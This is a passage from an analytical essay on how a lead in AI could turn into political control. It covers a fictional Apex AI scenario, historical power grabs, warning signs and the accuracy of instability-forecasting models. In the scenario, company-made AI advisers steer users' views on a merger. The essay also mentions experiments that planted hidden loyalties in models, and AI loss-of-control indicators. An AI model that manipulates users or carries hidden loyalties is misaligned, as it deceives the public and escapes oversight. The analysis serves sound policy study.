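80,000 Hours' survey includes a fictional scenario in which a company, Apex AI, gradually comes to dominate the council that runs American AI. By 2032, three years after Apex AI automates its research, AI companies supply most federal tax revenue and unemployment is rising. The council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers, controls most of the tax base and decides how to redistribute income. Most citizens can use only limited consumer versions of the AI.

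Each kind of power then protects the others, without Apex having to spend anything on an election. The president fails to block Apex's merger with its rival Paradox AI, which would give the combined company 60% of the computing power behind American AI. Blocking it would be ordinary antitrust policy, but the government would be acting against its largest taxpayer, and the economic models that predict a collapse run on Apex's technology. Apex or Paradox made most personal AI advisers, so people who ask theirs about the merger hear that it is in the national interest.

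By 2035 the American economy has tripled while other countries' economies have stagnated. If this took the six years from 2029, growth averaged about 20% a year. A country that began with a quarter of world output would then have half, roughly the share Forethought thinks a country would need to outgrow everyone else. The council also decides which countries receive help with AI, so other governments have a reason not to offend it.

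The stagnation abroad is the least convincing part. China begins automating its own AI research within months of Apex, and American companies would earn a fortune by selling AI to the rest of the world. For other economies to stagnate, the council would have to block most of those sales and keep its secrets for years. A single body that controls all American AI could at least attempt this, but competing companies would not.

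The scenario also assumes that nobody in government has a good second opinion. Economists at the central bank or in Congress who used another company's AI, or an open model a few months behind, could have checked the forecast of a collapse before the president gave in.

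## How the routes compare and what warning signs each shows

The routes from a lead in AI to political control differ most in how many people have to cooperate. The table compares them, with separate rows where two countries took different paths. It leaves out the American atomic monopoly, which never led to control of a rival.

| Case | Shock needed | Who must cooperate | Time from first visible step to control | Legality | When reversal becomes hard |
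|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | Civil war | 168 Spaniards, then tens of thousands of local allies | One year | Conquest | After the siege of Cuzco failed in 1537 |
| Bengal | Capture of the Company's fort at Calcutta | A few thousand soldiers, most of them Indian, and some local bankers and officers | Eight years | Partly lawful, since the emperor granted the right to collect taxes | Once Bengal's taxes paid for the Company's army |
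| South Korea | None that was real | Thousands of soldiers and police | Hours, but the attempt failed | Unlawful | If Yoon had stopped the Assembly's vote |
| El Salvador | Gang killings | Two-thirds of the Assembly, the police and the army | 11 months | Lawful in form, after the Assembly replaced the judges | Once no independent court could overrule the president |
| Coup with automated forces (hypothetical) | Not essential, but a crisis would speed up deployment | Possibly a handful of people | Years of deployment, then hours or days | Illegal | Once nobody else can defeat the machines or switch them off |
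| One national AI project (proposed) | An AI accident or fear of a rival | The president, company heads and perhaps Congress, then about ten people | Months or years | Mostly lawful | Once no rival developer or outside auditor remains |
| Dependence on one AI supplier | None | Officials who sign contracts and the supplier's managers | Years; neither side gained control in 2026 | Mostly lawful, though courts disagreed about the penalties for Anthropic | Once switching costs more than giving in |
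| Hungary | None | Two-thirds of parliament | 20 months | Lawful in form, though European courts ruled against several laws | Never fully reached, but undoing the changes took a two-thirds majority |
| Surveillance in China | Many small protests | Police, officials and suppliers | The party already ruled | Lawful under the party's own rules | Unknown |
| Wealth from AI (hypothetical) | None | Investors, staff, and politicians who choose not to intervene | Six years in the Apex AI scenario | Mostly lawful | Once the state depends on the company's taxes and systems |

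Gradual routes are not always slow. Orbán needed only eight months longer to rewrite Hungary's constitution than Pizarro needed to reach Cuzco.

AI would change the column on cooperation most. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026), a statistical study of coups, treats them as a coordination problem, as Singh does. It estimates separately how much people want a coup, how strong the regime is, and how good everyone's information is. The results depend on the model's assumptions, but the separation is useful because some policies make coup attempts rarer while others make them more likely to fail. Automated forces could make a coup more likely to succeed without making anyone want one. Most of the warning signs below show only that someone could take power, not that anyone intends to.

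### Preparation decides who can use a crisis

In several of these cases, leaders' ability to exploit a crisis depended on gradual preparation beforehand. Bukele's party had replaced El Salvador's top judges almost a year before the gang killings, so no court was likely to stop the state of emergency. Orbán had a two-thirds majority and a Constitutional Court full of his own appointees when the pandemic gave him a reason to rule by decree. Yoon had also prepared for months, but only by putting a loyal man in charge of defence and, as one court found, trying to provoke North Korea. He had not weakened the Assembly or the Constitutional Court, and they ended his martial law and his presidency.

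Suppose two countries each have a 10% chance of a serious crisis every year (all figures here are invented). In the first, the courts and legislature are independent, and a leader has a 5% chance of turning a crisis into lasting control. In the second, the leader has already captured the courts and legislature, and his chance is 50%. The yearly risk of lasting control is then 0.5% in the first country and 5% in the second. Over ten years, the risk is about 5% in the first and 40% in the second.

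Measures that concentrate power can benefit someone other than the leader who introduced them. Orbán wrote an election law that favoured the largest party, and it gave his opponent the majority needed to remove Orbán's president. A well-meaning government could automate its police to save money and leave the system to a successor who abuses it in a crisis. Legislators should therefore ask what each purchase or reform would let a much worse leader do in an emergency.

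Conversely, a crisis can help a leader on a gradual route. The gang killings helped Bukele, and small protests helped China's police build up their equipment.

Only a few cases support this pattern. A leader popular enough to replace the judges may also be popular enough to get away with exploiting an emergency, so popularity could explain both. Peltz's finding that abuse is less likely where courts are independent also supports the pattern, but popularity could explain that too. Preparation is also not always necessary, since Pizarro exploited a civil war he had done nothing to cause.

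### Signs of a crisis route

A warning sign is something observable that makes a route more likely and appears before anyone's control is entrenched. Four signs would suggest that someone could use a crisis to take power.

| Sign | Who could observe it | How early | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers without an end date | Anyone who reads the law or decree | Only when the powers begin | Nobody knows how long a war or pandemic will last |
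| Rushed deployment of military AI | Defence committees, auditors and suppliers | Months or years before a coup | A rival country is arming just as fast |
| Command rules that name one person | Officers, military lawyers and the engineers who build the system | Before deployment, unless the rules are secret | An army needs a clear chain of command |
| Sudden loss of outside access to the best models | Customers, researchers and outside testers | The same day, possibly months before anyone uses the advantage | The model is dangerous or has a security flaw |

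It is more informative to ask who besides the leader can end an emergency, and whether the government keeps changing its reasons for it, than whether it has an end date. End dates are easy to check but can mislead. Hungary's open-ended emergency law of March 2020 lasted only until June, while El Salvador's emergency has always had an end date and is still in force.

Skipping safeguards to deploy military AI faster is more worrying than the speed itself. An army can buy drones quickly and still keep its main safeguards, which are testing the drones and requiring two officers to approve an attack. Postponing both until after the crisis is therefore a warning sign. Weapons that can operate inside the country deserve more suspicion than weapons that guard a border.

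Almost every army has one person at the top, so a rule that names him is not alarming by itself. The danger is greatest when no one below him has to agree and the system has no instructions for an order that a court has forbidden. Engineers would probably notice this before the public, because someone has to decide what the software does when orders conflict. But they might have to break secrecy laws to report it.

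Outsiders have already lost access to strong models without a seizure of power, for example, after the export directive of June 2026. A more worrying sign would be independent testers losing access along with customers while a few executives or officials kept a version without safeguards. A company that wanted to avoid attention could keep its new model to itself and go on selling the old one, so that no one lost access.

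### Signs of a gradual route

The signs of a gradual route usually appear years before anyone has control, but they also appear in many countries where nobody is trying to gain it.

| Sign | Who could observe it | How early | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A widening gap between internal and released models | Employees and any outside testers with access | Months or years | Safety testing takes time |
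| Reliance on one AI supplier | Procurement officials, auditors and people who read public contracts | Years | Its model is the best or the cheapest |
| AI replaces officials without new oversight | Staff, unions, legislators and journalists | Years | Automation saves money and speeds up services |
| A rising share of state revenue from AI companies | Anyone who reads the budget or company accounts | Years, though the figures may come out a year late | The companies earn more and pay the taxes they owe |

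Public benchmarks cannot measure the gap between internal and released models. Companies could report how many months ahead their best internal model is and let an outsider verify this. A long gap could be harmless if it came from careful testing, so the outsider would also need to know who was using the model before its release and for what.

The number of suppliers is a poor measure of dependence, because two contractors may run the same company's model. A ministry could learn more by working with a backup system for a week and recording what failed. US agencies had six months to stop using Claude, which gives a rough idea of how long a full change may take.

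Which officials AI replaces also matters more than how many. A tax authority that replaces 10,000 clerks with AI may be less worrying than an election commission that replaces the 20 people who certify the result. In either place, an inspector needs to be able to find out what the AI did. Longview Philanthropy suggests the law could treat chat logs and records of AI agents' actions as government records that agencies have to keep. It also suggests having courts control access to these records, since a complete record of officials' work could be misused.

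Government revenue is the easiest of the four signs to follow. Longview Philanthropy calls the danger of a government depending on AI companies for most of its income an "intelligence resource curse", by analogy with oil. The United States is far from that dependence, because corporate income tax is still a small part of federal revenue. Norway has stayed democratic with a large oil income, so a growing share from AI companies would be evidence of danger only if there were also signs that the government had stopped caring about other taxpayers.

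### How well models forecast political breakdown

Nobody can test these eight signs against past AI takeovers, because there have been none. The closest test is the record of models that forecast coups, civil wars and the collapse of democracies. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), governments relied on experts' judgement for such forecasts for most of the time since the Second World War. The experts failed to predict major events, so researchers turned to statistics.

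The best-known model comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), by Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, covers civil wars, mass killings by governments, and sudden collapses of democracy or the state between 1955 and 2003. It identifies 141 episodes of instability, which began in only 1.9% of country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year).

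For 117 of these episodes, the researchers compared the country two years before instability began with stable countries in the same region and year. Their model used only four facts about each country: its type of government, its infant mortality, whether at least four neighbours had armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminated against a minority. It correctly classified just over 80% of both the unstable and the stable cases. Partial democracies split between hostile factions were the most prone to instability, with odds more than 30 times those of full autocracies, other things being equal.

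Goldstone and colleagues then tested the model on almost every country from 1995 to 2004, using only data that a forecaster would have had at the time. Of the 21 episodes of instability that began in that decade, 18 were in countries the model had ranked in the riskiest fifth two years earlier. But that fifth also included 233 country-years in which no instability began, so only 7% of the model's 251 warnings were correct. The model was still informative, because instability followed in only 0.3% of the country-years without a warning.

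Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, found that the model's predictive power had peaked in the decade that Goldstone and colleagues used for their test. It did relatively poorly in more recent years, and the Arab uprisings were not the only reason. Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the causes of instability change over time. This is a problem for forecasting an AI takeover, because AI could change who has to cooperate in a coup and so make the past a worse guide.

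Ward and Beger (2017), in *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes*, describe the six-month forecasts they have made for the Task Force since 2014. The forecasts cover coups, rebellions and protests that remove a country's leader. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014) reports that a model of this kind predicted about a quarter of such events, and that about half of its alarms came within six months of one.

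The same study warns that accuracy can be misleading for rare events. Its model was 99.2% accurate in a test with eight leadership changes and 3,764 months without one. Always predicting no change would have been 99.8% accurate but would have missed all eight changes.

Even a successful forecast of a rare event can give it a low probability. The model gave Thailand about a 9% chance of an irregular change within six months, and in May 2014 the army took power. The forecast was still useful, because the normal rate over six months is about 1%, roughly a ninth of the forecast. Predictive Heuristics' *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014) defends the 9% figure as 50 times the normal rate, based on 45 changes in about 27,000 observations, but this seems to compare a six-month forecast with a monthly rate.

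Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015) reports that the highest risk on the list for the first half of 2015 was 5.8%, for Burkina Faso. India ranked fourth, at 3.8%, and kept its elected government. Yemen, where rebels drove the president from the capital early that year, was not in the top five.

Models of leadership change also miss self-coups, because the leader stays in office. The Task Force's definition could easily miss a case like Hungary, because it mainly counts democratic decline when a country falls at least six points on a 21-point scale within three years. Djuve's *Forecasting Regime Breakdown* describes models that make separate monthly forecasts for coups, self-coups, popular uprisings and government-led reforms. The models draw on more than 2,000 regime changes over 230 years. Separate forecasts make sense because a sign of one route may be irrelevant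 to another.

V-Dem's *V-Forecast* is better suited to gradual routes. It estimates the chance that, within two years, a country will drop at least one step on a scale from liberal democracy to closed autocracy. *Varieties of Forecasts*, which describes the project, gives Hungary and Poland as examples of such declines. The forecasts combine three machine-learning models and more than 400 variables.

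In tests on the years from 2010 to 2019, the V-Dem models gave a country that declined a higher risk than one that did not 85% of the time. On a scale that reflects how many alarms are correct, they scored 0.45, compared with 0.04 for giving every country the same risk. V-Dem warns that the models are too complex to show which variables drive a forecast. A legislature therefore cannot learn from an alarm what it needs to fix.

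Newer systems analyze news headlines. The system in Vassallo, Philipp and colleagues' *Semantic Similarity Measures in Newspaper Text* compares the meaning of headlines from more than 170 countries with example headlines about each kind of event. Barcelona School of Economics' *Tracking Democratic Erosion in Real Time* lists coups, attacks on courts and attempts to evade term limits among the events covered, and says the system forecasts the risk for the next 12 months. The system finds events better than a fixed keyword search, especially gradual ones, which journalists describe in many different ways. But it can only find what newspapers report, so it would probably miss a secret loyalty and might work less well where the government controls the press.

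### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a country has a 1% chance each year that someone will begin to take lasting control. A warning system detects 80% of real cases and gives a false alarm in 20% of the years when nothing is wrong. In 1,000 country-years there will be ten real cases, and the system will catch eight. It will also raise 198 false alarms in the other 990 country-years. Only eight of the 206 alarms, or about 4%, will be true.

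If r is the yearly risk, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is rd / (rd + (1 − r)f). When r is small, false alarms outnumber true ones unless f is also very small.

| Example | Yearly risk | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 1% | 80% | 20% | 4% |
| Perfect detection | 1% | 100% | 20% | 5% |
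| Fewer false alarms | 1% | 80% | 2% | 29% |
| Task Force model, 1995–2004 | 1.7% | 86% | 19% | 7% |
| More common event | 11.4% | 80% | 20% | 34% |

Catching every real case barely raises the chance that an alarm is true, while cutting false alarms by nine-tenths raises it about sevenfold. The risk in the last row comes from *A Global Early-Warning System for Political Instability Using Machine Learning* (2026), a preprint that counts 662 events in 5,830 country-years, or about 11%. A broader definition of instability counts more events, which alone can make a warning system look much better.

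A higher alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real cases. In Ward (2013), a model of conflict outbreaks caught 21 of 33 outbreaks and gave 508 false alarms when the threshold was a 5% risk. With a 50% threshold, it gave no false alarms but caught only two outbreaks.

Waiting for several signs to appear together would also help. If two signs were independent and each had the detection and false-alarm rates of the basic example, 14% of double alarms would be true. With three signs the share would rise to 39%, but the system would catch only about half of the real cases. However, the signs of an AI takeover are probably not independent, and three signs that could share one innocent cause are not much better evidence than one. For example, fear of China could lead the US government to rush military AI, rely on one trusted supplier and restrict access to the best models, without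 any plan to take power at home.

An alarm that is usually wrong can still justify a modest response. In the basic example, an alarm raises the estimated risk from 1% to 4%, while a year without one has a risk of only 0.25%. A 4% risk justifies an audit, a parliamentary hearing or a second supplier, which are useful even if nobody is plotting, but it is far too low to justify arresting a minister or nationalising a company. Drastic responses would also be dangerous, because a government could use a false alarm about a company as an excuse to take emergency powers.

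The true rates for the eight AI signs are unknown. At least two of them, a sudden loss of access and models that companies use but do not release, appeared in the United States in 2026. Nobody had taken control by early December, but that is too soon to count the two signs as false alarms.

### Who is watching

Intelligence agencies track threats with a method called indications and warning. Analysts list the events that would probably come before an attack, then look for evidence that any of them is happening. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies the method to AI systems that escape human control. It calls a possible sign an "indicator" and a documented case an "indication", which helps separate speculation from evidence. Its scale runs from level 0, where there are no signs, to level 5, where control has broken down. At level 1 signs appear only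 in research, and at level 2 there are isolated incidents in real use.

Secret loyalties would be at about level 1 on this scale, because researchers have planted them in experiments. Someone could argue for level 2 because Grok 4 consulted Musk's views, although xAI said this was unintended. The scale suits faults that recur and become more common better than it suits a coup, because plotters try to prevent small incidents that would expose them. A country could therefore go from level 1 to level 5 overnight.

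*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024) offers a way to choose which warning signs to watch. Experts work together on a diagram of which developments would lead to which others, and use it to find early warnings of major progress in AI. Developments that lead to many others are good candidates. In a similar diagram of the routes to political control, the loss of an independent high court would probably be one of these, because it removes an obstacle to emergency rule, to gradual changes in the law and to the punishment of an AI supplier. However, a diagram can only include routes that the experts have thought of.

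Some groups are trying to measure the danger. The Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* describes 13 projects the non-profit has funded. One team is developing an index of how AI helps concentrate power under all types of government, including mature democracies. Formation Research is building a model to estimate the probability that power structures become permanently fixed. The news organisations CalMatters and The Markup plan to track AI companies' campaign contributions and lobbying.

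An index of power would be easy to publicise, but it would have to combine different kinds of things, such as a company's computing power and its influence over a minister. A country could have a low overall score and still be in danger if one company ran its army's software, so readers would need to see the separate parts as well as the total. Estimates of permanent control would be even harder to check, since there is no modern AI case to compare them with.

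In a call for proposals, Longview Philanthropy asked for "situation monitoring" because important developments may be secret or hard to distinguish from unimportant ones. It wanted researchers to follow relations between governments and leading AI developers, the use of AI in critical government work, and changes in the companies' internal rules and habits. It was especially interested in pressure on companies and in agreements intended to be secret. Applicants could propose legal analysis or independent teams to analyse public sources.

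Monitors could have followed most of what happened in El Salvador and Hungary from public sources, which also include thousands of Chinese police contracts. They would have learned much less about the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, where the important emails came out through a lawsuit. To see the most informative warning signs, monitors would need sources inside companies and armies, or a legal right to inspect those organizations.

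A right of inspection also carries risks. Longview Philanthropy suggests ways to check AI systems for hidden loyalties, including logs of training data and controls on who can use a model's weights, but warns that a state could use the same tools to control how companies train their models. Dividing the right among a court, a legislature and independent auditors would make this misuse harder, but it would also give more people access to the companies' secrets.
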